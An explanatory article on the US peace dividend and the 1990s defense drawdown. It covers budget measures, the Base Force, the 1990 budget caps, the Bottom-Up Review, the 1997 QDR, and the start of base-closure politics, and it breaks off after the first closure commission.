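# The post-Cold War peace dividend and the 1990s defense drawdown

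## What was the peace dividend, and how large was it?

The peace dividend is the money, labor and industrial capacity that a country frees when it spends less on its military because a threat has receded. The phrase usually refers to the years after the Cold War, which ended between 1989 and 1991. In those years the United States carried out a drawdown, a planned, multiyear reduction in its military budgets, forces and facilities. Most of its allies also cut their forces, and Russia's shrank the fastest.

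The American drawdown started from a high point. Defense budgets began to climb steeply in the last year of Jimmy Carter's presidency and kept climbing under Ronald Reagan until 1985, when they were half again as large as in 1980, after inflation. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in Moscow that year. Mehuron (1999) argues in *The Peace Dividend*, a chart page in Air Force Magazine, that Gorbachev's reforms and diplomacy eased tensions almost at once, and that Congress and the public then became unwilling to pay for large increases, especially given the large federal deficit. The budget fell slightly every year from 1986. The events that people now remember as the end of the Cold War came later. East Germany opened the Berlin Wall in November 1989, Germany reunited in October 1990, the Warsaw Pact (the Soviet-led military alliance) dissolved in July 1991, and the Soviet Union broke up that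 December.

The phrase "peace dividend" predates the end of the Cold War. According to Economists for Peace and Security (2007), an earlier, narrower use referred to the gains of private companies whose share prices would probably rise once a war ended. By the late 1960s economists were applying it to public money. President Johnson's Council of Economic Advisers estimated in 1968 that defense spending could fall by $15 billion in the first eighteen months after a peace in Vietnam. Barry Popik's *Peace Dividend* reproduces two early examples from the Oxford English Dictionary, both skeptical. Fortune warned in June 1968 that such dividends would be slower and smaller than many people expected. Forbes concluded in 1975 that new government spending had used up the Vietnam dividend before the war ended.

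Expectations of a peace dividend were high again in the winter of 1989–90. Air Force Magazine's *The Peace to End All Wars* (1990) complained that politicians and pundits were already planning how to spend it, with the public's approval. The editorial mainly criticized William Kaufmann of the Brookings Institution, who had proposed cutting defense spending by about half over ten years, to $160 billion in 1999 at 1990 prices.

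### Reading a defense budget

Congress does not hand the Pentagon cash. It grants budget authority, which is legal permission to sign contracts and place orders. Outlays are the payments that follow, sometimes much later. As the Department of Defense explains in *National Defense Budget Estimates for FY 2025* (2024), Congress approves the full price of a ship at the start, and the last payments on an aircraft carrier may fall a decade after the vote. Budget authority therefore turns first and outlays trail behind. In the 1980s budget authority peaked in fiscal 1985, while outlays stayed on a plateau until fiscal 1989. (A fiscal year begins on October 1 and takes the number of the calendar year in which it ends.)

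Inflation complicates any comparison of spending across years. Current dollars are the amounts as Congress voted them or the Treasury paid them. Constant dollars restate those amounts in the prices of one chosen year. To convert current dollars to constant dollars, an analyst divides by a deflator, a price index that equals 100 in the chosen year, and multiplies by 100. In the Pentagon's example, the 2005 budget of $483.9 billion, with a deflator of 62.02, equals $780.2 billion in 2025 dollars.

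The measured size of the 1990s drawdown depends heavily on whether the figures are adjusted for inflation. The main source here is *Defense Budget for FY2001*, a set of tables published in February 2000 by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. In current dollars, budget authority for national defense was almost the same in 1985 ($294.7 billion) and 2000 ($293.3 billion). In constant 2001 dollars, it fell by about a third, from $448.4 billion to $301.6 billion.

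"National defense" in these tables covers the Department of Defense, which accounts for more than 95 percent of the total, and related work elsewhere, chiefly the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons activities. No official table lists a "peace dividend". It is always calculated by subtracting defense spending from a baseline, which is a past or planned level of spending, so its size depends on the baseline used.

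### The drawdown in money and people

The table shows the drawdown at five-year intervals. Dollar amounts are in billions of constant 2001 dollars, and personnel are in thousands.

| | 1985 | 1990 | 1995 | 2000 | Change, 1985–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget authority, national defense | 448.4 | 393.3 | 304.1 | 301.6 | −33% |
| Outlays, national defense | 391.6 | 393.9 | 309.3 | 298.8 | −24% |
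| Outlays as a share of GDP | 6.1% | 5.2% | 3.7% | 3.0% | −3.1 points |
| Procurement (budget authority) | 138.2 | 97.7 | 47.1 | 55.1 | −60% |
| Operation and maintenance (budget authority) | 121.9 | 116.7 | 107.8 | 108.7 | −11% |
| Active-duty troops | 2,151 | 2,069 | 1,519 | 1,382 | −36% |
| Defense Department civilians | 1,029 | 1,023 (1989) | 822 | 661 | −36% |

All of these figures come from the Congressional Research Service. The values for 2000 are estimates made during that fiscal year. The dollar rows leave out the Gulf War of 1990–91 because allied governments paid for most of it, but the GDP row includes it. The source has no civilian count for 1990, so the table uses the 1989 count.

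More than a third of the fall in defense budget authority between 1985 and 2000 had happened by fiscal 1990, which began five weeks before the Berlin Wall opened. Gorbachev and the deficit both contributed to that early decline, but the tables don't show how much each did. Procurement, the buying of weapons and equipment, accounted for nearly three quarters of the decline, while the number of active troops dropped by only 4 percent. The large troop reductions came after 1990. Over the next ten years, the number of active troops fell by 687,000, or a third.

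Between 1985 and 2000 the active forces shrank by 769,000, the civilian workforce by 368,000 full-time equivalents and the organized reserves by 324,000. The Army went from 17 active divisions to 10, the Navy from 542 ships to 316, and the Air Force from 25 active tactical wings to 13.

Procurement made up 32 percent of the Defense Department's budget in 1985 but accounted for 56 percent of the reduction by 2000. At the low point in the mid-1990s, the country was buying about a third as much equipment each year as in 1985. *Planning for a Deep Defense Drawdown* (Murdock, Crotty and Sayler, 2012), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls this a "procurement holiday". The study allows that the holiday may have been justified at first, since the Reagan buildup had left the services with large stocks of modern weapons. But such savings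 are partly postponed spending, because the weapons wear out and have to be replaced.

Operation and maintenance, the account that pays for fuel, repairs, training and much of the civilian payroll, hardly fell. Because the forces were shrinking, its spending per active service member rose by almost 40 percent, from about $57,000 to about $79,000 in 2001 prices. A base or repair depot costs money until it closes, whereas the Pentagon can stop ordering a fighter within a budget cycle. Spending on the Department of Energy's defense work grew by 12 percent.

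The often-quoted halving of defense's share of GDP overstates the cut. In current dollars, defense outlays rose from $253 billion in 1985 to $291 billion in 2000, while GDP grew from $4.1 trillion to $9.6 trillion. The share fell more because the economy grew than because the Pentagon restrained spending. Defense also fell from 26.7 to 16.3 percent of federal spending, but the Congressional Research Service attributes that trend as much to the growth of other programs, above all Social Security and Medicare, as to defense cuts.

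Real defense outlays fell 27 percent from 1990 to 1999, to about $218 billion in 1990 prices. That was nearly $60 billion more than the annual spending Kaufmann had proposed as sufficient.

### Earlier drawdowns

The United States had cut its forces twice earlier in the Cold War, after the wars in Korea and Vietnam. Murdock and colleagues at CSIS found that the Defense Department's total budget authority, in constant 2013 dollars, fell 43 percent after Korea, 33 percent after Vietnam and 36 percent after the Cold War. The table above puts the post-Cold War decline at 33 percent. The CSIS figure differs because it covers the Defense Department alone and runs to the year when budget authority was lowest. In the Congressional Research Service's series, the Department's budget authority fell from $436.4 billion in 1985 to $277.2 billion in 1998, also a 36 percent decline.

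By this measure the post-Cold War drawdown was of ordinary depth, but it was slow. The budget fell for three years after Korea, seven after Vietnam and thirteen after 1985, so the average annual decline was about 17 percent, 6 percent and a little over 3 percent respectively. Murdock and colleagues also point out that the post-Cold War drawdown did not follow a shooting war. Much of the saving after Korea and Vietnam came from the end of combat, whereas the cuts of the 1990s had to come out of a peacetime establishment.

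The three drawdowns rank differently by other measures. Active troops fell by 19 percent between 1952 and 1955, when the budget was dropping fastest, by 40 percent between 1968 and 1975, and by 36 percent between the 1987 peak and 2000. As a share of GDP, the post-Cold War dividend was the smallest of the three. Defense outlays fell from 6.2 percent of GDP at the 1986 peak to 3.0 percent in 2000, a drop of about 3 points. They had fallen by nearly 5 points in each of the earlier drawdowns, from 14.2 to 9.3 percent between 1953 and 1960 and from 9.4 to 4.6 percent between 1968 and 1979.

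The percentages also depend on the first and last years chosen. The Center for American Progress, in *A Historical Perspective on Defense Budgets*, attributes a 27 percent cut to Eisenhower after the Korean armistice and a 29 percent cut to Nixon. The starting date may explain part of the difference from the CSIS figure for Korea. The armistice came in July 1953, and real budget authority had already fallen 14 percent in the fiscal year that ended that June.

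### How the baseline changes the answer

By the mid-1990s, people reading the same budgets disagreed about whether there had been a peace dividend. Mike Moore, editor of The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked where it was and called the reductions modest. Air Force Magazine's *Percentages of Reality* (1995) answered that those who could not see it "are not looking very hard", and put the budget at about 40 percent below its Cold War peak. That figure was high, since the Congressional Research Service's series gives 33 percent for fiscal 1995 and 35 percent for fiscal 1996. The two sides also used different baselines, as Moore was considering how much spending remained now that the Soviet Union was gone, while the magazine was measuring how much had been cut since 1985.

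The largest well-known estimate of the peace dividend, by Mehuron, is about $2.1 trillion. It compares the Defense Department's actual and planned budgets from 1985 to 2004 with what they would have been if annual budget authority had stayed at its 1985 peak of $424.6 billion in 2000 dollars. Budgets at that level would have totaled $8.5 trillion over the twenty years, while the actual and planned budgets came to $6.4 trillion.

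The arithmetic is sound, but two assumptions raise the total. First, the article appeared in November 1999, so its figures for 2000 to 2004, which account for about $750 billion of the saving, were projections. Budgets rose sharply after 2001, and much of that saving never occurred. Second, the calculation starts from 1985, the peak of a buildup. Congress probably would not have funded that level until 2004 even if the Cold War had continued, since the defense budget had already been falling for four years when the Berlin Wall opened. If the same calculation starts in 1990, with that year's budget of $368.7 billion as the baseline, the dividend through 2004 drops to about $1.15 trillion.

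For estimating only the savings from the end of the Cold War, 1990 is probably the better baseline and outlays the better measure, since they record money the government actually spent. If real defense outlays had stayed at their 1990 level, the United States would have spent about $780 billion more (in 2001 dollars) over the following ten years. That averages less than 1 percent of GDP a year. The estimate assumes that spending would otherwise have stayed flat, which nobody can test.

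Robert Higgs, an economic historian, reached almost the opposite conclusion from Mehuron's. In an article written in 2001 for the Independent Institute, a libertarian research organization, he compared defense spending in 1995–2000 with spending in the ordinary years of the Cold War. He defined those as fiscal 1955–1965 and 1974–1980, when the United States was neither building up its forces on a large scale nor demobilizing. Outlays averaged $281 billion a year in the ordinary Cold War years and $278 billion in 1995–2000, both in 1999 dollars. On his account, the Korean, Vietnam and Reagan buildups were temporary rises above a fairly steady level of spending, and the drawdown of the 1990s returned spending to that level even though the enemy that had justified it no longer existed. By this reckoning, the dividend was $3 billion a year, or $18 billion over the six years.

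Higgs's $281 billion and Mehuron's $424.6 billion are not directly comparable. The difference between 1999 and 2000 prices is only about 2 percent on Higgs's own assumption. Coverage matters much more, because Mehuron counted budget authority over twenty years and Higgs counted outlays over six. The gap between budget authority and outlays was especially wide in 1985, when budget authority for national defense exceeded outlays by $57 billion in 2001 dollars because Congress was approving weapons much faster than the Pentagon was paying for them.

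Congressional Research Service tables of national defense outlays in 2001 dollars allow both baselines to be compared using the same data. Actual spending in fiscal 1995–2000 totaled $1,775 billion. This was about $575 billion less than if outlays had stayed at their 1985 level, and about $140 billion less than if they had matched the average for Higgs's ordinary Cold War years, which is $319 billion a year in this series. On these figures, spending in the late 1990s was some 7 percent below the Cold War norm, whereas Higgs found it almost exactly equal. The choice of price index probably explains some of the discrepancy. Higgs used the deflator for the whole economy, whereas the Pentagon's indexes also reflect military pay, fuel and medical costs.

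The norm also averages two different periods, 1955–1965 and 1974–1980. Outlays in the late 1990s were 14 percent below those of the first period and about 5 percent above those of the second. Higgs's main point still holds after the recalculation. The Congressional Research Service notes that real outlays in 2000 almost equaled the average for peacetime years of the Cold War, in the same report that shows budget authority down by a third.

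His comparison leaves out the number of people in the military. The active forces numbered 2.5 million in 1960 and 2.1 million in 1977, but fewer than 1.4 million in 2000. Even against the Cold War norm, this was a substantial dividend in young men and women available for civilian work. Each person who remained in the forces cost much more to pay, train and equip.

A third kind of baseline is what a government had planned to spend in future years. In November 1989 Defense Secretary Richard Cheney told the services to find $180 billion in reductions for fiscal 1992 through 1994. Lawrence Korb, a former assistant secretary of defense then at Brookings, accused him of playing a numbers game. According to Air Force Magazine, Korb objected that the $180 billion was a total for several years and would come from planned budgets, not current ones.

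Cheney's April 1989 plan had the Defense Department's budget authority rising from $290 billion in 1989 to $322 billion in 1992, $336 billion in 1993 and $350 billion in 1994, for a total of $1,008 billion for 1992 through 1994. Subtracting $180 billion leaves $828 billion, an average of $276 billion a year. Keeping the budget at its 1989 level would have cost $870 billion over those three years. In current dollars, then, only $42 billion of the $180 billion was a cut below the 1989 level, and the other $138 billion was planned growth.

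Adjusting for inflation weakens Korb's criticism. By the deflators the Pentagon later used, the Department would have needed about $980 billion over those three years to keep its 1989 purchasing power. Most of the planned growth was an allowance for rising prices. Cheney's $828 billion would have cut real spending by about 15 percent, which is less than the headline suggested but too much to dismiss as an accounting trick.

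A worse weakness of a planned baseline is that it can count reductions in an overly optimistic forecast as savings. In February 1986 the Reagan administration expected a defense budget of $396 billion for fiscal 1991. Successive plans lowered that forecast to $365 billion, $324 billion, $321 billion and, in April 1989, $311 billion. Anyone counting from the first plan could have claimed $85 billion in savings for 1991 before the Berlin Wall came down, although the actual budget had risen from $279 billion in 1987 to $290 billion in 1989.

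Cheney's reductions grew instead of ending as those forecasts had. The plan the administration sent to Congress in January 1990 cut only $96 billion from 1992 through 1994. A year later, when the administration was planning a smaller force, the cut was $174 billion. The budgets that took effect for those years, the last of them Bill Clinton's first, totaled $793 billion, excluding the Gulf War. That was $215 billion below the April 1989 plan, a deeper cut than the one Korb had dismissed.

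## Who decided how much to cut, and on what reasoning?

More than one decision pushed defense budgets far below Cheney's April 1989 plan. The Pentagon reviewed the size of its forces in 1989–90, 1993 and 1997. In 1990 the White House and Congress also set the defense budget for several years ahead, in negotiations that were mostly about the federal deficit.

### The Base Force

Military planners were studying a smaller force before the Berlin Wall opened. According to *The Development of the Base Force, 1989-1992* (Jaffe, 1993), budget analysts on the Joint Staff, which serves the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sounded out congressional aides and White House budget officials in autumn 1988. They concluded that the defense budget would fall by about 25 percent in real terms over five years. The Pentagon's civilian leaders expected a cut of about 10 percent. Admiral William Crowe, then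 chairman, did not act on the analysts' proposals because he thought offering smaller forces without a new strategy would invite further budget cuts.

General Colin Powell succeeded Crowe as chairman on October 1, 1989. He had met the Soviet leaders as Reagan's national security adviser, and he had believed since 1988 that the changes in their country were fundamental. He also had more authority than earlier chairmen, because the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 allowed him to direct the Joint Staff and advise the president without first negotiating a common position with the heads of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps.

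On November 6, three days before the Wall opened, Powell gave his staff notes on the world he expected in 1994. *The Base Force* (Jaffe, 2000), a set of excerpts from the same history, lists his forecasts. He expected the Soviet Union to become a federation or commonwealth with half its former forces, the Warsaw Pact to collapse and Germany to reunite. He thought American involvement was most likely in Korea and the Persian Gulf.

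Powell asked his staff what the United States would need to remain a superpower. He did not base the size of the force on a particular enemy, arguing that nobody could predict where the country might have to fight. He also expected the public and Congress to demand cuts whatever the Pentagon said. Without a plan of its own, he thought, the Pentagon would have to accept reductions so fast that they would break the all-volunteer force. In February 1990 he named his proposal the Base Force, to present it as a minimum. It would reduce active troops from 2.1 million to 1.6 million and organize the force into four groups, for the Atlantic, the Pacific, sudden crises and nuclear deterrence.

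The service chiefs opposed Powell for different reasons. General Alfred Gray of the Marine Corps argued that geography, not the Soviet threat, had determined the size of his service. Admiral Carlisle Trost of the Navy had visited the Soviet Union that October and found it still modernizing its carriers and submarines. General Carl Vuono of the Army thought Powell's numbers too low. The Air Force was more willing to shrink, but General Larry Welch wanted more bombers. General Maxwell Thurman, who led the US command for Latin America, complained that Powell had not explained how he reached his views.

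Thurman had a point. One service chief told Snider that someone had decided in advance what the country needed and then made sure the planning produced it (*Strategy, Forces and Budgets*, 1993). Another participant said the 25 percent reduction was a bargaining position, because if Cheney had offered Congress 40 percent, members would have accepted it and asked for more.

Lewis, Roll and Mayer (1992) took a more favorable view in *Assessing the Structure and Mix of Future Active and Reserve Forces*, concluding that the process worked because all the participants raised and debated options. Jaffe's figures support them on the details. Gray persuaded Powell to raise the Marine Corps from 150,000 to 159,000, and the plan that went to Congress gave it 170,600 in 1995. But the final plan's total of 1.63 million active troops by 1997 was close to Powell's original proposal.

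Jaffe wrote the official history for the chairman's office, and Powell wrote the foreword, so her account may give him too much credit. But Snider, who interviewed many of the participants, also describes the chiefs' role in the main decisions as marginal.

### Cheney's hedge against a Soviet revival

Neither Cheney nor Paul Wolfowitz, his under secretary for policy, shared Powell's confidence about the Soviet Union. In early 1990 Wolfowitz had his staff prepare a separate plan. They described three possible worlds at the end of the decade: one of peaceful competition, one with a troubled Third World, and one in which a turbulent Soviet Union kept Europe tense. They designed a strategy and a force for each, then ran war games to see how a force designed for one world would cope with the others. For the peaceful world, which they considered likely, they recommended a force almost identical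 to Powell's.

Powell's and Wolfowitz's staffs reached the same answer, but accounts differ on whether they worked independently. Snider writes that only Powell and Wolfowitz themselves had contact across the two efforts. Jaffe reports that the retired general who led Wolfowitz's team consulted the officers drafting Powell's plan. If she is right, their agreement is much weaker evidence for the answer than if the staffs had worked separately.

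Wolfowitz's main addition was to show how the Pentagon could halt the reductions if events went badly. He also wanted to reach the Base Force in 1997 instead of 1994, partly to leave time to reverse course. Air Force Magazine, introducing its excerpts from Jaffe, wrote that Cheney did not approve the plan until he was sure he could reverse the drawdown. Jaffe herself makes the milder claim that planning for several futures gave Cheney greater confidence that the force was adequate and that he could justify it. Cheney also needed an answer to critics in Congress, who said his budget ignored the changes in Europe. He endorsed the Base Force in June 1990, and President Bush announced the 25 percent reduction on August 2, as Iraq was invading Kuwait.

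The hedge for later years was called reconstitution. If a global rival returned, the Pentagon would form new units around small cadres of experienced soldiers and restart large-scale arms production. Snider traces the idea to Wolfowitz's worry that Soviet reforms might fail, and to the need to give the large, politically influential reserve forces a military purpose after the Cold War. Congress refused to cut the reserves nearly as much as the administration planned. By early 1993, as the prospect of global war faded, reconstitution had become mainly an argument for preserving the arms industry.

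### The 1990 budget summit

Congress would decide how much of Powell and Cheney's proposed force to pay for. Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, set out his own strategy in four speeches between March 22 and April 20, 1990. He recommended cutting $16 to $18 billion from the administration's request for fiscal 1991. Les Aspin, who chaired the corresponding House committee, held hearings to show that the request was out of date. Snider found that senior officials sped up their own planning because they feared losing control of the drawdown.

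On June 19 Cheney told the budget negotiators that cutting forces by 25 percent would save only 10 percent of the budget. The Congressional Budget Office put the saving at 17 to 27 percent. Cheney had assumed that the Pentagon would shrink its forces but keep modernizing them as planned. The Budget Office's range depended on choices such as slowing new weapons programs and moving work to the reserves.

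The deficit determined how much to cut. By spring 1990 officials expected it to be $131 billion higher than they had forecast the previous autumn. Under the Gramm-Rudman law, which set deficit targets, a gap that large would trigger automatic cuts of 25 percent in defense and 38 percent in domestic programs. Neither party would accept those cuts, so in October negotiators agreed on a package to reduce the deficit by $500 billion over five years, which Congress enacted as the Budget Enforcement Act of 1990. Snider writes that defense was a secondary consideration in these final talks. The Democrats were protecting domestic programs, and the White House was trying, unsuccessfully, to avoid new taxes.

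The Act capped the spending that Congress approves each year. The table gives the caps on budget authority in billions of current dollars. The totals for 1991–93 are the sums of the three separate caps.

| | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 288.9 | 291.6 | 291.8 | no separate cap | no separate cap |
| International | 20.1 | 20.5 | 21.4 | no separate cap | no separate cap |
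| Domestic | 182.7 | 191.3 | 198.3 | no separate cap | no separate cap |
| Total | 491.7 | 503.4 | 511.5 | 510.8 | 517.7 |

The defense cap for 1991 was $18 billion below the administration's request, at the top of Nunn's range.

For three years, Congress could not spend defense savings on domestic programs, because those programs had their own ceiling. If it had cut another $10 billion from the Pentagon in 1992, the money could only have reduced the deficit. Domestic budget authority did rise by $15.6 billion between 1991 and 1993, but the negotiators had written that increase into the caps.

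The arrangement also protected the Pentagon. It gave defense planners three years of predictable budgets, and the negotiators kept the cost of the Gulf War outside the caps. Members who wanted more money for domestic programs had little to gain from deeper defense cuts. Many were also reluctant to lose defense jobs while the economy was growing slowly after a recession.

The Base Force's planners, however, had assumed a 10 percent reduction in long-term budget authority, whereas the agreement required 25 percent, according to *Balancing Strategy, Forces, and Resources*, a RAND study by Larson, Orletsky and Leuschner (2001). The Joint Staff's analysts had predicted a decline of that size two years earlier. Congressional Research Service figures show that real budget authority fell 23 percent between 1990 and 1995. The administration kept the planned force and made much of the additional saving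 by cutting long-term modernization. Powell had already told senior commanders in August 1990 that budget pressure had turned the force he intended as a minimum into a maximum.

Starting in fiscal 1994, the year of Bill Clinton's first budget, a single cap covered all three categories, so savings on defense could go to domestic programs again.

### The Bottom-Up Review

Clinton chose Aspin as his defense secretary. In Congress, Aspin had dismissed the Base Force as "less of the same", a smaller force that still followed Cold War priorities. He wanted to design a new force from the bottom up, using the Gulf War to estimate how large it should be. His "Desert Storm equivalent", the force he thought one regional war would require, included seven Army divisions, a Marine division, 24 Air Force fighter squadrons and up to four carrier groups. General Merrill McPeak, the Air Force chief of staff,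 called it "Desert Drizzle". By his count, the Air Force had sent about 33 fighter squadrons to the actual war, and allies had supplied the equivalent of another 24.

On March 27, 1993, Aspin told reporters that he would cut $131.7 billion more than the last Bush plan. He did not yet know what force the new budget would buy, and said a "Bottom-Up Review" would determine that later. Nunn complained of "numbers grabbed out of the air". *The Legacy of the Bottom-Up Review* (2003), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives the fullest account of what followed. The account is hostile, and the magazine is the journal of the Air Force Association, but Aspin's own statements support its central charge. He admitted to having only "marginal control" of the details and said he was treading water.

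Over the summer the Joint Staff looked for a force that would fit the budget. An earlier article in Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the first analysis pointed to a larger force than Clinton's budget could cover. Officials then considered "win-hold-win", under which US forces would win one regional war while holding the line in a second, then turn fully to the second. Critics renamed it "win-lose-lose". Members of Congress and allied governments objected, and within weeks Aspin adopted the two-conflict standard, which required US forces to be able to win two major regional wars at nearly the same time.

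The force Aspin chose was almost the same as the win-hold-win force. It had the same number of fighter wings and added only one active and one reserve aircraft carrier, both of which the review justified by the need for a peacetime presence overseas. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Joint Staff had first calculated that two simultaneous wars would take 24 fighter wings. The published review assigned those 24 wings to a new, more demanding option, "Two Nearly Simultaneous MRCs Plus" (an MRC is a major regional conflict), which Aspin rejected.

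Larson and colleagues also mention planned improvements, especially in the ships and aircraft that carry troops to a war. These improvements made the new standard somewhat more credible, since a force that moves faster can cover two wars with fewer troops, but some were not in place by 1999.

Aspin's own unit of measurement, the Desert Storm equivalent, allows a rough check of the forces the review kept. Two equivalents would need 14 Army divisions, 16 fighter wings and eight carriers. Counting reserves, the review kept 20 fighter wings and 12 carriers, which was enough on paper. But it kept only 10 active Army divisions. The other four would have had to come from 15 National Guard brigades, equal to about five divisions, and these part-time soldiers would have had to be ready in time.

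The Bottom-Up Review saved much less than planned. Larson and colleagues report that the planned savings were $104 billion against the Bush baseline, less than Aspin had announced in March. Some Pentagon policymakers privately expected about $17 billion. That October, Aspin conceded that his budget was $13 billion short of paying for the force. The government saved about $15 billion over fiscal 1994–1999, roughly 1 percent of Defense Department spending in those years. Compared with the last Bush plan, the review reduced the number of troops but saved almost no money. The 1990 agreement and Bush's later budgets account for much more of the financial drawdown.

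### The 1997 Quadrennial Defense Review

Congress required another review in 1997, the first Quadrennial Defense Review, or QDR. The Pentagon assumed a flat budget of $250 billion a year in 1997 dollars. Within that limit, it wanted to raise procurement to $60 billion a year by 2001 to replace weapons bought during the Reagan buildup. It planned to find much of the money by eliminating 60,000 active, 55,000 reserve and 80,000 civilian posts. It kept the two-conflict standard, and with it nearly all of Aspin's force.

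| | 1990 | Base Force (for 1995) | Bottom-Up Review (for 1999) | 1997 QDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Army divisions | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Aircraft carriers, with reserve | 13 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Active Air Force fighter wings | 24 | 15 | 13 | just over 12 |
| Reserve Air Force fighter wings | 12 | 11 | 7 | 8 |
| Active troops, millions | 2.07 | 1.65 | 1.42 | 1.36 |

The unit figures come from Snider and from *Quadrennial Defense Review* (1998), a study by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The last two troop figures come from Air & Space Forces Magazine and are the levels the Pentagon planned for 2003 just before and just after the QDR.

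GAO examined how the Pentagon had concluded that it needed this force. Analysts had simulated two overlapping wars set in 2006, one in Korea and one in Southwest Asia. They tested the existing force and then versions 10, 20 and 30 percent smaller, with every service losing the same share. The 10 percent cut removed one Army division, two fighter wings, one carrier group, and a share of Marine and support forces. Senior officials judged even that cut too risky, although the simulations showed that a force close in size to the existing one would succeed in some circumstances.

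The analysts never tested a force with fewer ground troops and more aircraft, or the reverse. Officials told GAO that their models were too crude for such comparisons and that they could not have won the services' agreement to the changes in the time available. The simulations therefore offer some evidence against an equal cut for everyone, but none that the existing mix of forces was best.

Senior officials had asked the services for reductions that would save $4 billion to $6 billion, but the services offered $3.7 billion. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Projections From the QDR* (1997), many critics thought the Pentagon was cutting forces too far and relying on efficiency savings that nobody could measure.

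### How strategy, forces and money drifted apart

Larson and colleagues compared what officials had assumed about strategy, forces and money in each of the three reviews, what they had decided, and what happened afterward. They found a growing gap between what the strategy required, the forces available to carry it out and the budget for those forces.

The main cause they identified was an assumption, common to all three reviews, that a force built for major war could handle peacekeeping and other small operations at little extra cost. Planners designed the force to stop large armored invasions and treated the smaller operations as "lesser-included cases." But the operations of 1993–98 were frequent, large and long, and by some accounts they eventually tied up as many troops as a major war would. The Pentagon paid for operations and support with money it had meant for new weapons, so modernization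 fell behind. In the autumn of 1998 the service chiefs reported serious readiness problems.

The comparison shows that the plans were inconsistent, but not which part was wrong. Larson and colleagues emphasize the shortage of money and call for more attention to the true cost of the strategy. They did the work for RAND's Project AIR FORCE, which does research for one of the services that wanted larger budgets. A reader who considered the two-conflict standard excessive could use the same findings to argue for a more modest strategy.

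Later reviews suggest that small budgets were not the whole explanation. RAND's *Defense Planning in a Time of Conflict* covers the next four QDRs, from a period when defense spending rose sharply, and finds a similar gap at the end of that period. According to the report, few people believe that any of the dozen major reviews since the Cold War linked strategy, forces and money satisfactorily. *The History and Politics of Defense Reviews* (Cohen 2018) argues that such reviews are as political as they are analytical.

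### The dispute over regional threats

All three reviews replaced the Soviet Union with regional enemies as the main reason for keeping large forces. Some critics, prominently Carl Conetta of the Project on Defense Alternatives, a research group, thought the Pentagon had kept a smaller version of its Cold War military and then looked for wars to justify it. The group's *Critique of US Military Planning* (1996) argues that the Pentagon's regional wars resembled the war it had once expected in central Europe, but on a smaller scale. The Pentagon also kept the same kinds of forces: heavy armored divisions, large carriers and expensive piloted aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *Quadrennial Defense Review 2010* later used similar language to describe an earlier style of planning for "smaller versions of Cold War-era conventional conflicts".

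Powell's reasoning gives the critics some support, because he sized the force by asking what a superpower needed and rejected planning against specific threats. The Pentagon also kept the Base Force levels it had set before the Soviet Union broke up, maintaining, as GAO's *Force Structure* (1993) noted, that they still fitted the international situation. Powell could reply that his 1989 forecast had already allowed for a Soviet retreat, but Cheney could not, since he had accepted the Base Force partly as insurance against a Soviet recovery.

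Planners were already concerned about regional threats before the Berlin Wall fell. Joint Staff officers had pressed for more regional planning since 1987. Jaffe recounts that in 1989 they wanted plans for the Persian Gulf to focus on an Iraqi attack into the Arabian Peninsula. Wolfowitz resisted because he still saw the Soviet Union as the main danger there. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The standoff in Korea also outlasted the Cold War, and the United States was already committed to defending South Korea.

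Defenders of the Base Force treated the Gulf War as proof that they had been right, and the administration told Congress that the victory was a "clear vindication" of the strategy's main ideas. By Snider's calculation, the forces the United States sent were equal to two thirds of the Army divisions and Air Force fighter wings in the 1995 Base Force, and half of its carrier groups. He writes that this persuaded many people that it was wise to keep enough forces for two regional crises. But if one war took two thirds of the Army's divisions, even the Base Force could not have fought two wars of that size at once, and the Bottom-Up Review's force was smaller. The war showed that a large regional conflict was possible, but not that a second would break out at the same time.

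The defenders' other main argument was the pace of peace operations, which Air & Space Forces Magazine puts at four times the Cold War level, for a force a third smaller. That pace is a good reason to doubt that the military could have shrunk much further while presidents kept sending it abroad. It is a weaker justification for the kind of force the Pentagon kept, because planners had designed that force for armored warfare and assumed that peacekeeping would need few dedicated forces.

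## How were bases closed when Congress had long blocked closures?

Smaller forces needed fewer bases, but the Pentagon could not close major bases without Congress's cooperation. The country had about 3,800 military bases in 1990, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures*, and most analysts agreed this was too many. Yet no major base closed between 1977 and 1991.

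Closing a base takes jobs from one district, while the savings are spread across all taxpayers. That district's member of Congress therefore has a strong reason to defend the base, and other members have little reason to push for closure, especially if they have bases of their own. Political scientist Kenneth Mayer gives a small example in *The Limits of Delegation*, an article published by the libertarian Cato Institute. The Naval Academy opened a dairy farm in 1911 after contaminated milk gave midshipmen typhoid. When the Navy tried to close the farm in 1965, Congress passed a law forbidding it. The Navy later calculated that buying milk commercially would save $260,000 a year, or about a tenth of a cent per American. Congress lifted the ban in 1998.

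### The 1977 rules

Until the 1970s Congress mostly left closures to the Defense Department, which shut bases in several large waves. A 1977 law required the secretary of defense to request each major closure in the annual budget and to include studies of its budgetary, strategic, operational, environmental and local economic effects. According to Mayer, Congress also banned some studies of possible closures, required environmental impact statements, and attached riders to spending bills to protect particular bases.

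Closing a base was still legal, but the Pentagon had to name it long before closing it, which gave local opponents time to organize. The Pentagon also needed money from Congress to move troops and equipment, so the base stayed open if Congress did nothing. The Heritage Foundation's *The Army Base Closings Bill* points out that lawmakers could block a closure by refusing to provide this money.

Members also had reason to distrust the Pentagon. Dick Armey, a Texas Republican, told the House in 1988 that administrations of both parties had used the threat of closures to influence votes. When Congress asked for budget cuts in 1986, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger offered to close three bases, all in the districts of prominent Democrats, including the Speaker of the House.

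### The first commission

Armey proposed letting an independent commission choose which bases to close. Congress adopted the idea in October 1988, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci appointed twelve commissioners, who drew up the list themselves. That December they recommended closing or realigning 145 bases. (To realign a base is to move some of its units or work elsewhere.) Congress could reject the list only as a whole, and it did not. Pease Air Force Base in New Hampshire was the first to close, in spring 1991.

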